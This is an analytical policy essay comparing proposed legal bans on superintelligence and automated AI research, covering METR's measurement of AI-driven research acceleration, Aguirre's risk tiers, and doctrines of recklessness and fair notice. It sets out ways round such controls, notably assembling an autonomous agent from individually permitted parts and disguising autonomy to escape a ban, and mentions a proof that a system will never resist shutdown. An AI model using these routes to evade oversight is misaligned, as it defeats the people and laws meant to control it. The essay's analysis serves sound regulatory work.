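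In the training result, one found system helped produce another, which the ControlAI plan prohibits. Google could reply that more efficient training doesn't itself improve the finished model, although Google could improve the model by using the saved computation for more training. Under the UK draft, it matters that an engineer specifies AlphaEvolve's goal and test but not the designs it finds, and that engineers check a new circuit before putting it in a chip but after the design stage is over. If Google argued that the entire search is a single stage that the engineer approved at the start, a court would probably disagree, because a company could then also approve a year of research at once.

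Running a calculation 23% faster cuts its time by about 19%. Since this saved only 1% of Gemini's total training time, the calculation must have taken up about 5% of it. A 1% saving is not a great acceleration of the whole process. But Google also said that AlphaEvolve had cut the time needed to optimise this kind of code from weeks of expert work to days of automated experiments. That looks like automating research, and the American clause sets no minimum for "automate".

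Google's AlphaChip is a neural network that arranges large blocks of circuitry on a chip. Google has used it for several generations of TPU, although outside researchers dispute how much better it is than conventional layout software. It is plainly a found system, but Miotti said the plan did not cover the use of AI in chip design. The UK draft does cover it if the chip is mainly for AI. Under the draft, using AlphaChip to arrange a TPU might be a crime unless someone had approved the design in advance, though it could still legally arrange a phone's processor.

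| System | ControlAI plan | UK draft | US bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic tuning of settings | Legal if handwritten | Probably legal | Probably legal |
| Coding assistant used by AI engineers | Banned if it helps considerably | Legal if people approve each stage | Probably banned |
| AlphaEvolve, improving model training | Probably banned | Probably banned | Probably banned |
| AlphaChip, arranging an AI chip | Legal | Probably banned | Probably legal |

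ControlAI wrote both the plan and the UK draft, so it seems to have become stricter about chip design between 2024 and 2026. One reason to be stricter is that better chips make every training run cheaper. But conventional layout software does the same job by fixed rules and is not an AI system under section 2, so the draft would let a company use it to lay out a TPU without approval, even if it produced a better chip than AlphaChip.

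The UK wording handles coding assistants best, because it distinguishes a tool that an engineer uses from a system that runs the project. Unless the rule about perfunctory approval is added, it is also the easiest of the three to satisfy in form only.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A drafter could measure how much AI is speeding up research instead of classifying systems. METR tried to measure this in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

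METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Most of the public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

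When METR included models from other developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The estimate also depends on access to unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, noted that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump rather than lasting acceleration, and that recent internal models had raised an earlier estimate of about 1.7 to 1.9.

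METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, while other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though researchers described "signs of life".

If people at Anthropic still choose and approve the main stages of research, a company can double its speed without much of the material autonomy that section 6 of the UK draft requires. The ControlAI plan and the US bill are better suited to stopping this kind of acceleration, because neither depends on who approved the research.

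Readers have to take much of METR's conclusion on trust. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence might help other AI developers. Bot Mutiny also reports that Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR disclosed all of this, and none of it makes the estimate wrong, but it does leave the estimate open to question.

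### Measured speed as a legal limit

A law that banned a twofold acceleration would have to say what was accelerating. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why the answer makes such a difference. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. The argument treats a model's ability as the product of its training compute and the gains from better algorithms, so their growth rates add together:

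growth in ability = growth from compute + growth from algorithms

Suppose compute and algorithms each contributed one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. To double that total without faster growth in compute, algorithms would have to contribute three units, so algorithmic progress would have to triple. If algorithms already contributed twice as much as compute, algorithmic progress would have to rise 2.5-fold to double the total. Cotra uses a range of two- to threefold to allow for some uncertainty.

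Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In the simple model that Cotra uses, progress depends on the square root of each, so doubling or tripling progress through labour alone takes four to nine times as much of it. Improvements also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises Cotra's estimate of the current speed-up in labour to about tenfold. The square root is an assumption, and Cotra accepts that the true figure could be much higher or lower.

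| What the law might measure at Anthropic | Estimated increase |
|---|---|
| Progress on well-specified tasks (METR) | About 2 times |
| Algorithmic progress (Cotra) | 2 to 3 times |
| Code merged per engineer, compared with 2024 (Anthropic) | 8 times |
| Effective research labour (Cotra) | About 10 times |
| Informal estimates by staff, as reported by Cotra | About 12 times |

A prosecutor applying the words "greatly accelerate" would cite the bottom of this table, and Anthropic's lawyers would cite the top. The staff estimates are the weakest evidence. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey on research automation for its small sample and question framing, and noted that people find such questions hard to answer accurately. A controlled experiment would be better, but it could understate AI's effect because engineers used to working with AI may refuse to give it up for the tasks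 where it helps most.

Anthropic's voluntary safety policy already includes a numerical threshold. As Cotra describes it, the company crosses this threshold when its progress reaches, or is about to reach, twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic said in a securities filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thought it already had. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that models from as early as 15 July had crossed the company's early warning threshold, although it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

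The disputed summer figures differed only slightly. In its public August report, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version the company put its central estimate just below two and acknowledged that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is mostly a question of candour under a voluntary policy, but under a criminal statute it could decide whether anyone had broken the law. The margin of error is many times larger than that difference.

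The law would also have to separate AI's contribution to faster progress from other causes. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised progress to 1.8 times the old rate. A ban that applies once total progress doubles would then take effect, while one that applies only once AI alone doubles progress would not. METR describes the 80% figure as a guess.

Comparing a company with its own past also creates odd results. A new company has no earlier rate, so it could automate all its research from the first day without accelerating. An established company that had been slow would reach the limit sooner than one that had always been fast. Because the measurement covers a whole company over many months, it doesn't identify which system to switch off and is ready only after the research has happened.

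A regulator could still use the figure to decide which companies to inspect. For example, it might require companies to open their records if their rate of progress rose to 1.5 times its earlier level. A mistaken estimate would then lead to an unnecessary inspection instead of a prison sentence. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to prevent further acceleration over the next year, so officials would have reason to check often.

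Inspectors would need better access than METR had. Section 25 of the UK draft would let the Home Secretary authorise an inspection on reasonable grounds to suspect an offence such as automating AI research. Inspectors could then enter the laboratory, demand its records and test its systems, and a company that refused without a reasonable excuse would commit an offence. They could use records of past experiments to check something more definite than speed, such as whether a person or an AI system had proposed each experiment, and how long anyone spent reading the proposal before approving it.

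## Tool AI as a combination of limits

A limit on any single property of AI restricts useful systems along with dangerous ones. A ban on autonomous AI would prohibit driverless taxis, and a ban on general AI would prohibit most chatbots. Aguirre's proposal permits autonomy, generality and intelligence separately and sets strict limits only on systems that combine all three.

He argues that in early 2025 only humans combined the three at a high level, and that a machine that did so could replace a person entirely. A system that lacks one of them still needs people to act on its answers if it is passive, choose its jobs if it is narrow, or do the hard parts if it is weak.

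### Five risk tiers

An appendix to the essay counts how many of these properties a system has to a strong degree:

- Autonomy is strong if the system can carry out long tasks or complex real-world actions without much human oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so. Self-driving cars and trading bots qualify.
- Generality is strong if the system has a wide scope, does tasks that nobody specifically trained it for, and can learn new ones. GPT-4 qualifies.
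- Intelligence is strong if the system matches human experts at the tasks it does best. A general model must do so across a broad range of tasks. AlphaFold qualifies, as does OpenAI's o3, but GPT-4 does not.

The count determines the developer's duties. Several involve a safety case, which is a documented, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

| Tier | Strong properties | Before training | Before deployment |
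|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | None | No duty | No duty |
| RT-1 | One | No duty | Possibly an approved safety case, depending on risk and use |
| RT-2 | Two | Register with the national authority | Approved safety case showing that the risk of major harm is below a set level, and independent audits |
| RT-3 | All three | Get a safety and security plan approved | Safety case guaranteeing the same limit on risk, plus requirements such as a kill switch that nobody can remove |
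| RT-4 | Any number, if the system exceeds a compute cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

Keep The Future Human gives an auction-bidding bot, a small language model and AlphaGo as examples of the least worrying systems, each strong in one property. Systems strong in two would need "major efforts to manage".

The table allows systems with all three to be licensed, although the essay's main text says the gate "must remain closed" to full AGI. This is partly because Aguirre reserves "full AGI" for systems that perform essentially all human cognitive tasks at least as well as the top experts, whereas RT-3 begins at ordinary expert level across a broad range of tasks. The licence might also be impossible to get. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025), published four weeks before the essay, has nearly the same tiers but requires a mathematical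 proof that an RT-3 system will never resist being turned off. The essay instead requires a safety case that guarantees a limit on risk, which would give a regulator more room to approve a system. Both versions ban systems with all three until the developer satisfies the authorities, whereas the US bill's ban on superintelligence is permanent.

The two texts also define Tool AI differently. The Future of Life Institute defines it as any AI that people can control with the level of assurance its tier requires. An RT-3 system with the necessary proof would therefore be Tool AI despite having all three properties. Legislators who exempted "Tool AI" from a ban would have to specify which meaning they intended.

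Counting properties leaves out how dangerous a particular skill is. A model that only designs viruses has one strong property, so it belongs in RT-1 with AlphaFold. In a footnote, Aguirre says that an expert virology system should probably go in a higher tier even if it is narrow and passive. The count also ignores how close a system is to each threshold. A system just below all three falls into RT-0, which carries no duties, though it might be more worrying than AlphaFold.

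### Safe harbours from strict liability

Because regulation takes years to write, Aguirre would change liability law first. Creating or operating a system with all three properties would count as "abnormally dangerous", as handling explosives does in American law. The developer would be strictly liable for any harm the system caused. Executives and directors would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. A judge could also order a dangerous project to stop.

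A developer could return to ordinary liability, which depends on fault, by claiming a safe harbour. Besides the one for systems well below the compute caps, there are four:

- A weak system performs below human expert level at the tasks it is intended for.
- A narrow system has a fixed and quite limited set of tasks, for which its developer specifically designed and trained it.
- A passive system has very little ability to act or do complex tasks without direct human involvement, even after modest modification.
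- A guaranteed system comes with a proof of safety or a risk analysis showing negligible expected harm.

To claim one of these, the developer would write a safety case and have an agency or accredited auditor approve it.

The safe harbour defines "weak" by the tasks for which the developer intends the system, while the tiers are based on the tasks it does best. A company could therefore say it intended its agent to replace a hospital's entire medical staff, show that the agent was worse than the staff, and claim that it was weak, even if it could write software as well as any professional. A drafter could prevent this by using the tier definition in both places.

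Aguirre expects most companies to respond to such liability by not building full AGI until they can make it trustworthy. This is plausible for harms a company could afford to pay for, but less so for a disaster that would cost more than the company is worth, because bankruptcy limits what it can lose. Aguirre accepts that liability is ultimately the wrong mechanism for preventing large-scale risks and wants regulation to take over, with lighter regulatory duties replacing the safe harbours.

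### Campaigns for tool AI since the essay

The Future of Life Institute, which Aguirre now runs, promotes tool AI as the alternative in its campaign against superintelligence. In its 2025 standards document, the institute promised that tools could deliver almost all the benefits that companies cite as reasons to build AGI. The essay is a little more cautious. It concedes that cures for diseases would take longer and calls this "a real cost".

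In February 2026 the Future of Life Institute started Protect What's Human, a campaign for AI regulation in the United States. Hardin (2026), in *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*, put its budget at up to $8 million and named Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina as the first states. A month later, the institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration* called for people to have "authority and capacity to understand, guide, proscribe, and override AI systems". ControlAI, Pause AI, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders endorsed it. Such broad support was probably easier to get for a principle about human control than for a table of tiers.

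In May, the Future of Life Institute again published a detailed proposal, A Better Path for AI, which draws on both the declaration and Aguirre's essay, according to the institute's newsletter issue *Pope Leo XIV on AI*. In the institute's podcast episode *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*, Aguirre argued for tools built for particular purposes, with liability, limits on access and safeguards outside the AI itself. *The biggest AI companies are racing to replace humans* (Donline, 2026), a blog post by a signatory of the declaration, lists the framework's main parts, including compute governance, a tiered system of assurance, and an "autonomy-responsibility framework" meant to make controllable tools more profitable than autonomous agents.

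The last item singles out autonomy, whereas the essay's tiers weigh the three properties equally. If a company's responsibility rose with autonomy alone, the operator of a driverless taxi would bear more responsibility than the developer of a question-answering system that surpassed every human expert. The tiered assurance might correct this, since Donline says it would increase with capability and risk.

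A campaigner can support tool AI without supporting Aguirre's graduated rules. Aguirre also endorses the ControlAI plan, which relies on outright prohibitions, though he thinks it would take more political will than his own plan would.

### What "and" and "or" do to a ban

A legislature could ignore the licences and ban some combination of the three properties. If each property is either high or low, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 types of system. A ban on systems high in all three would forbid one type, a ban on those high in at least two would forbid four, and a ban on those high in at least one would forbid seven.

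| Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence | Example | Ban on all three | Ban on any two | Ban on any one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | Siri in early 2025 | Legal | Legal | Legal |
| High | Low | Low | Roomba vacuum cleaner | Legal | Legal | Banned |
| Low | High | Low | GPT-3 | Legal | Legal | Banned |
| Low | Low | High | AlphaFold | Legal | Legal | Banned |
| High | High | Low | Auto-GPT running on GPT-4 | Legal | Banned | Banned |
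| High | Low | High | Waymo's driverless taxi | Legal | Banned | Banned |
| Low | High | High | o3 in a chat window | Legal | Banned | Banned |
| High | High | High | GPT-6 Astra in an agent scaffold | Banned | Banned | Banned |

The ratings of GPT-3, AlphaFold and o3 come from the Future of Life Institute. Aguirre had no example of full AGI in March 2025. GPT-6 Astra probably belongs in the last row today, because it is a general model that can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

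Banning systems with any one of the three properties would outlaw AlphaFold, which campaigners often cite as an example of AI they want to keep. Banning systems with any two would outlaw driverless taxis, which the MIRI draft agreement explicitly protects. Only a ban limited to systems with all three would allow most of the AI that campaigners promise to keep, and even that ban may cover a product already on sale.

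The US bill's list of precursor traits works like the last column. Any one of the six traits makes a system illegal, so of the 64 possible combinations of present and absent traits, the list permits only the one with no traits present. If the bill banned only systems with at least two of the traits, it would permit seven combinations, and if it banned only systems with all six, it would permit 63.

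A drafter who turns a ban into an exemption has to change "and" to "or". A ban on AI that is autonomous, general and intelligent is the same rule as an exemption for AI that is passive, narrow or weak. The essay's safe harbours correctly use "or". An exemption for AI that is "passive, narrow and weak" would cover only the first row of the table, and the developers of AlphaFold would be strictly liable along with the developers of AGI.

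Requiring all three properties for a ban also makes it more likely that assessors will permit a dangerous system by mistake. Suppose they have a 10% chance of misjudging each property, independently of the others, and the system has all three. Under a ban on systems with all three, a single mistake would permit it, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. A ban on any two would require at least two mistakes, which has a chance of about 2.8%, and a ban on any one would require three, which has a chance of 0.1%. For a harmless system with none of the properties, the order is reversed: the chance of wrongly banning it is about 27% under a ban on any one, 2.8% under a ban on any two, and 0.1% under a ban on all three.

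In practice, mistakes would not be independent, because developers would encourage some of them. Under a ban on systems that combine all three properties, a company only has to show that one is low, so it would choose whichever was easiest to reduce or disguise. For a language model, that would usually be autonomy, because most of it comes from the scaffold.

### How one disputed rating changes the verdict

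If a ban covers only systems that combine all three properties, nobody needs to settle whether AlphaFold is autonomous, because it isn't general. Legal disputes would be about systems that are clearly strong in two of the properties and debatable in the third.

In February 2025 the Future of Life Institute placed OpenAI's o3 in RT-2, as general and intelligent but not autonomous. At the time, the definition of strong autonomy covered only what a system was able to do. The essay's version, published in March, added systems that someone "can easily" make autonomous. By then OpenAI had already used a version of o3 in Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports by itself. Under the March wording, o3 should probably have moved to RT-3. OpenAI would then have needed an approved plan before training it, and a simple ban on systems that are general, intelligent and autonomous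 would have made it illegal.

Someone who prefers the February wording could cite *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, in which Feng and colleagues propose measuring autonomy separately from capability, in tests where a user works alongside the agent. Under that approach, o3 in a chat window and o3 in Deep Research are two systems with different autonomy ratings. This is fairer to the company selling the chat product, but a short program would be enough to turn the same model into a system with the forbidden combination.

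The March wording addresses the danger better, but it rules out a kind of AI that Aguirre wants to keep. He praises "smart and general passive 'oracles'", which answer questions without acting. If a scaffold can easily make any strong language model act, hardly any such model qualifies as passive. Aguirre admits in a footnote that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that can't easily be turned into an agent. He suggests deliberately training models to plan poorly, or building oracles that avoid questions about what to do. The second safeguard would be easy to remove from a model with public weights, and he says elsewhere that regulators should assume people will remove any safeguard they can.

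The essay rates MuZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned to play Go, chess, shogi and Atari video games without being given the rules, as both general and intelligent. A game of chess takes many steps, and MuZero plays it without help, so an assessor who counted games as long tasks would call it autonomous too. It would then need a kill switch and an approved security plan. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and an assessor who rated each network alone would call each one narrow, as the essay calls AlphaGo. MuZero falls into RT-1, RT-2 or RT-3, depending on these two judgements.

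The condition that a general model must match experts "across a broad range" produces an error in the other direction. Aguirre imagines developers using half of a compute budget on general training and the other half to make the model superhuman in one area. If they chose chemistry, the model could discuss anything about as well as an ordinary person and would outperform every chemist. It would not count as strongly intelligent, because its expertise covers only one field. If it did not act on its own, it would be in RT-1, the same tier as GPT-3.

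### Permitted parts that form a forbidden system

The verdicts so far concern single systems, but general ability could instead come from a collection of AI services, as Eric Drexler described in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). Each service does a limited task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, with limited time and resources. Some services coordinate others, and some build new services when a user needs something that no existing one can do. The collection can therefore learn to do almost anything, including improving AI, although it need not contain a general agent with goals of its own.

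Drexler considered this both a likely course for AI and a safer one than building a single powerful agent. Aguirre adopts the idea for Tool AI, combining AI components with ordinary software in ways people can follow. Only the combined system would be both highly general and highly capable, and people would strictly control it. Such a system might take more engineering effort than one enormous network, but he thinks a compute cap would help by making the enormous network impractical.

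For a law that examines components one at a time, the same design is a way round the ban. Imagine a wholesaler that wants software to run its purchasing and gets three parts from three suppliers:

| Part | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General model as strong as o3, trained to plan poorly and unable to use tools | Low | High | High | RT-2 |
| Planner that finds the cheapest order for a list of steps | Low | Low | High | RT-1 |
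| Execution program that sends emails and payments exactly as instructed | Low | Low | Low | RT-0, or not AI |

The wholesaler's programmer connects them as follows:

1. A manager enters a goal, such as keeping the warehouse stocked for less than £200,000 a month.
2. The general model lists possible steps, with their costs and which depend on which.
3. The planner puts the steps in order.
4. The execution program carries out the next step and returns the result, perhaps a supplier's reply.
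5. The general model updates the list, and the process repeats from step 3.

The combined system can act for weeks without direction, and can probably handle many jobs besides purchasing if the manager changes the goal. It has all three properties and belongs in RT-3, even though none of its parts was above RT-2. None of the parts was autonomous either, so the autonomy came from connecting them.

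An inspector would have to test the assembled system, because adding up the ratings of its parts doesn't give the rating of the whole. If the programmer replaced the general model with GPT-3, the system would still contain a general part and an intelligent part. But as a whole it would be expert only at putting steps in order and poor at nearly everything else, so it would not be strongly intelligent.

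### Rules for assembled systems

The most direct answer is to regulate the whole system as well as its parts. Aguirre's essay does this most clearly for compute, where the total for an answer includes the training of every network that contributed to it. A program that used five different models, each trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, would reach 1.5 × 10^27 and exceed the cap of 10^27, though each model alone would be legal. The rule would hardly affect collections of narrow tools. Reaching the cap would take about five million separately trained models, each using as much training compute as the essay estimates for AlphaFold.

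The tiers work less well for systems assembled from parts that are already trained. RT-3 requires approval of a plan before training, but the wholesaler trained nothing, and its suppliers had finished training before anyone joined the parts, so only the duty before deployment could still apply. A drafter should treat connecting the parts as a form of development that needs the same approval.

The law would also have to define where a system ends. The wholesaler emails suppliers, some of whom use AI to answer, and their answers affect the next order. Read literally, the accounting rules would add the suppliers' models to the wholesaler's total unless a person had significantly changed the replies. The law could avoid this by limiting a system to the parts that one organisation controls or has arranged to run together. But two cooperating companies could then split a forbidden system between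 them, so the rule would also need to cover such deliberate arrangements.

A second answer is to cover anything that someone could easily turn into a banned system. American law does this for machine guns. Its definition includes a weapon that someone can "readily" restore to automatic fire, a part designed solely to convert a gun into a machine gun, and any collection of parts that one person possesses and that can be assembled into a machine gun.

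The last of these would be too broad for software. Most companies already have programs that send emails and payments, and many have planning software, so subscribing to a strong general model would give them all the parts. The US Supreme Court faced a similar difficulty in 1992 over a pistol sold with a conversion kit. The buyer could use the parts to build either a lawful long rifle or a tightly regulated short one. The court decided that the manufacturer had not made a short rifle, partly because an ambiguous law with criminal penalties should be read in the defendant's favour. The wholesaler's parts also have a lawful arrangement, in which an employee reads and approves each order.

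The "easily" test would make more sense if it applied only to the general model, the hardest part to replace. The planner and the execution program would stay legal, and the model's developer would have to show that common software could not turn the model into an autonomous agent. The wholesaler's model would have to be tested with an external planner, because a model trained to plan poorly might look safe until someone supplied one. Restricting the code that joins the parts would achieve little, because a general model good at programming could write it.

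The third answer is to make the assembler responsible. Aguirre's compute caps bind those who create, provide or host models but not end users, so liability would be an important way to reach a company like the wholesaler. He proposes joint and several liability, under which an injured person can recover the full amount from any responsible party, and the responsible parties then divide the cost among themselves. If the purchasing system caused £10 million of damage and the wholesaler could pay only £500,000, the general model's developer might have to pay the other £9.5 million, which would give it a strong reason to watch for customers building agents.

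The safe harbours would decide who shared this liability. The planner's maker could claim that its product was narrow and would normally pay only if it had been at fault. The general model's developer would say that its model was passive, which would depend on whether connecting two ordinary programs counts as "modest modification". Connecting them probably should count, since otherwise the safe harbour would protect the supplier of the most important part. The essay does not settle whether a part keeps its safe harbour once someone builds it into a system that has none.

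Holding the assembler liable works least well in the open market that Drexler described, where services might find and hire one another as each job required. The person who set the goal might not know which services took part, and each provider could truthfully describe its own service as limited. A drafter could treat whoever set the goal and paid for the work as the assembler. That would be reasonable for a company that ordered a large project, but harsh on a customer who typed one sentence and could not have known what the services would assemble.

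## Intent, burden of proof and amendment in doubtful cases

Criminal law usually treats a customer who unknowingly sets off a forbidden combination of AI services differently from someone who planned it, even though both did the same thing. How much AI a ban leaves legal in practice therefore depends on its definition of superintelligence, what a developer must have intended or foreseen, who has to prove it, and who can change the rules later.

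### Deliberate and reckless offences

A person can commit the main offence in section 7 of ControlAI's draft either deliberately, by engaging in activities "designed to develop, or facilitate the development of," a superintelligence, or by acting with "reckless disregard" of the risk of doing so. The maximum penalty in both cases is life imprisonment.

Under Section 7, developers accused of the deliberate offence cannot argue in their defence that they hoped for benefits, followed a voluntary safety code, or did the work as "an adjunct to research for other purposes". Suppose a university team deliberately makes a model better at breaking into networks to learn how to protect hospitals. Under the draft, work designed to improve a precursor skill counts as facilitating superintelligence, so the team's purpose would not be a defence.

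These exclusions do not apply to the reckless offence, where the court asks what a reasonable person would have done. Reasonable people take some risks for good reasons, as surgeons do. The court must also consider any extra precautions the developer took to prevent superintelligence, such as removing hacking manuals from the training data, but not those meant to control it afterwards, such as a better off switch.

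The draft defines recklessness more broadly than English law usually does. In *R v G* (2003), the House of Lords quashed the convictions of two boys, aged 11 and 12, who had set fire to newspapers behind a shop and caused about £1 million of damage. It held that a person is reckless only if aware of the risk. Under section 8, a developer can be reckless by failing to give a risk "due consideration", if a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would have considered it. An engineer at a leading laboratory could therefore be guilty without having thought of the danger.

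The US bill's criminal penalties also cover reckless violations, according to Reason. Under American law, people are usually reckless only if they consciously disregard a substantial risk, which would protect an engineer who never thought of the risk. Few people at the leading companies could use that defense, because the bill's sponsors have said publicly that current models can automate AI research and hack into computers. The September summary by Sanders and Casar also proposed penalties for attempts to "circumvent" the ban. A prosecutor might accuse a company of circumvention for training a system to stay just short of a forbidden trait, even though the company would consider that compliance.

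### When a narrow tool improves a listed skill

Suppose a small British company trains a program to translate old banking software into a modern programming language. The company never wanted the program to be able to break into networks, but an outside tester finds that the program's new version can break into 30 of 100 practice networks without human help, up from 10 for the previous version.

It has not committed the deliberate offence, because it did not design its work to improve hacking. A prosecution for recklessness could go as follows:

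1. Section 8(2) presumes that there was a substantial risk of facilitating superintelligence, because the company's activities "have resulted in" a material improvement in a precursor skill. The prosecutor does not have to show how a translation program might lead to superintelligence.
2. The prosecutor must still prove that the company failed to consider the risk properly, or went ahead when a reasonable developer would have stopped.
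3. If the company also broke one of the precautions set by regulation, and the breach was materially connected with the risk, that is enough to establish recklessness unless there is evidence to the contrary. The precautions must include screening the training data, so a careless filter could be the breach.

The second step protects careful developers. If the company tested for hacking ability, noticed the improvement and delayed the release while trying to remove that ability, a jury would probably acquit. If it read the tester's report and sold the program anyway, its defence would be much weaker, because the court must consider any failure to act on test results.

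It is unclear whether a developer can rebut the presumption in section 8(2). The rule about broken precautions applies only "in the absence of evidence to the contrary", but section 8(2) omits those words. A prosecutor could argue that Parliament left them out on purpose, making evidence about the program's real risk irrelevant. British courts would probably resist this argument. In *R v Lambert* (2001), a man caught with cocaine said he had not known what was in his bag, and the statute appeared to make him prove it. Most of the law lords thought such a clause should require a defendant only to raise some evidence, which the prosecution would then have to disprove.

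Congress could not safely copy the British presumption. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the US Supreme Court overturned a murder conviction because the judge had told the jury that the law presumes people intend the ordinary consequences of their acts. The jurors might have thought they had to presume intent, which the prosecution had to prove.

### The defence for individuals

Section 22 of the UK draft extends liability to individuals who are partly responsible for someone else's offence, or who take part in activities that contribute to it. Read literally, this could include a technician who maintained the translation company's servers. The section then gives individuals a defence if they can show all of the following:

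- They had no intention of taking part in activities that "would or might" amount to an offence or contribute to one.
- They could not reasonably have known that they were doing so.
- They took all reasonable steps to avoid it.

The technician could probably show all this, but the company's lead engineer would struggle with the second condition. Better programming ability often brings better hacking ability, so the engineer could hardly claim to have had no way of knowing that the work "might" contribute to an offence.

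Companies can't use the defence. Even for someone who qualifies, it adds little to the ordinary rules on recklessness, because a person who could not have known of a risk and took every reasonable step to avoid it was not reckless. The defence matters most for junior staff, because section 22 does not otherwise require them to have known or intended anything.

Section 23 might also help a company that reported its own mistake. It requires the Home Secretary to set up a self-reporting scheme, so that fear of prosecution does not deter people from disclosing accidental results. But the offences would take effect three months after the bill becomes law, and the Home Secretary would have up to six months to set up the scheme. Until the scheme is in place, the translation company might have to decide whether to report its program without knowing what protection it would get.

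### Fair notice and near-equivalents

Under the US Constitution, a criminal law must give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids, and courts can strike down a law that is too vague. This limits how broadly Congress could describe forbidden AI, but drug law shows that Congress can go beyond a fixed list of banned items.

Congress passed the Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act in 1986 because chemists were making small changes to banned drugs and selling the results legally. Most courts read the Act as setting two conditions for a substance meant for human consumption to count as an analogue. Its chemical structure must be "substantially similar" to that of a listed drug. It must also have a substantially similar or greater effect on the nervous system, or the seller must claim or intend that it does.

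Stephen McFadden sold powders known as bath salts, some of which contained a stimulant called MDPV. The Drug Enforcement Administration used an emergency power to ban MDPV by name in October 2011, but prosecutors charged McFadden under the Analogue Act for earlier sales. The trial judge did not tell the jury that McFadden had to know either that the powders were controlled or what made them analogues. In the Supreme Court's *McFadden v. United States* (2015), Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that the prosecution had to prove more than those instructions required. The court voted 9–0 and sent the case back for further consideration, according to SCOTUSblog's *McFadden v. United States*.

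The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS clarifies the knowledge requirement applicable to prosecutions* (2015) explains that prosecutors can prove the necessary knowledge in either of two ways. They can show that the defendant knew the substance was controlled, and hiding the sales might be evidence of this. Or they can show that the defendant knew the specific features that made it an analogue, even if the defendant didn't know that the law banned it.

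A superintelligence ban could use the same structure, listing certain systems by name and also banning any system "substantially similar" to them in ability. A developer would be guilty only after learning that its system was banned, or after seeing test results that showed the similarity. This would protect the translation company until it received the tester's report.

The drug law's condition about chemical structure would not carry over well to AI, because systems built in much the same way, such as the Evo genome models and GPT-3, can have very different abilities. A ban would have to rely on similar abilities alone, and so would lose one of the two conditions that limit the drug law's scope.

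Even with both conditions, defence lawyers think the drug law is too vague. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers told the Supreme Court in *McFadden v. United States* (2015) that federal appeals courts used several markedly different tests of structural similarity and that scientists had no agreed standard. It feared that verdicts would depend on the whims of juries. The court's decision about knowledge did not settle how similar two substances must be. But according to Midpage's *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the court cited *Gonzales v. Carhart* for the principle that requiring a guilty state of mind reduces concerns about vagueness. Similarity between AI systems might be even harder to measure, since two models could get the same total score on a broad test but be good at quite different things.

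### Whether "could lead to" gives fair notice

The US bill defines a precursor characteristic as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. If the list is complete, the words "could lead to" would hardly matter, because developers would only have to check their systems against the six descriptions. Those descriptions also contain vague words, such as "greatly".

If other characteristics can also count, developers would have to predict the course of AI research. A longer memory, better mathematics or a cheaper training method could each lead to superintelligence. The phrase sets no minimum probability or time limit.

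Eight days after *McFadden*, the Supreme Court struck down a comparable clause in *Johnson v. United States*. The clause imposed longer sentences on people with previous convictions for crimes that presented "a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". Judges had to imagine an ordinary instance of each crime and then guess how much risk was enough. The phrase "could lead to" would require a judge to imagine a system that nobody has built and guess how today's systems might contribute to it. The court accepted that a law may use a phrase like "substantial risk" when it applies to what a defendant actually did, so a ban on taking specified risks with an existing system would be less likely to be struck down.

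It helps the sponsors that courts tolerate more vagueness in business regulations than in laws aimed at the general public, because companies can consult lawyers and ask the regulator. The bill's prison sentences weaken that argument, as does its coverage of reckless violations. The drug law was upheld partly because it required knowledge, which is harder to prove than recklessness.

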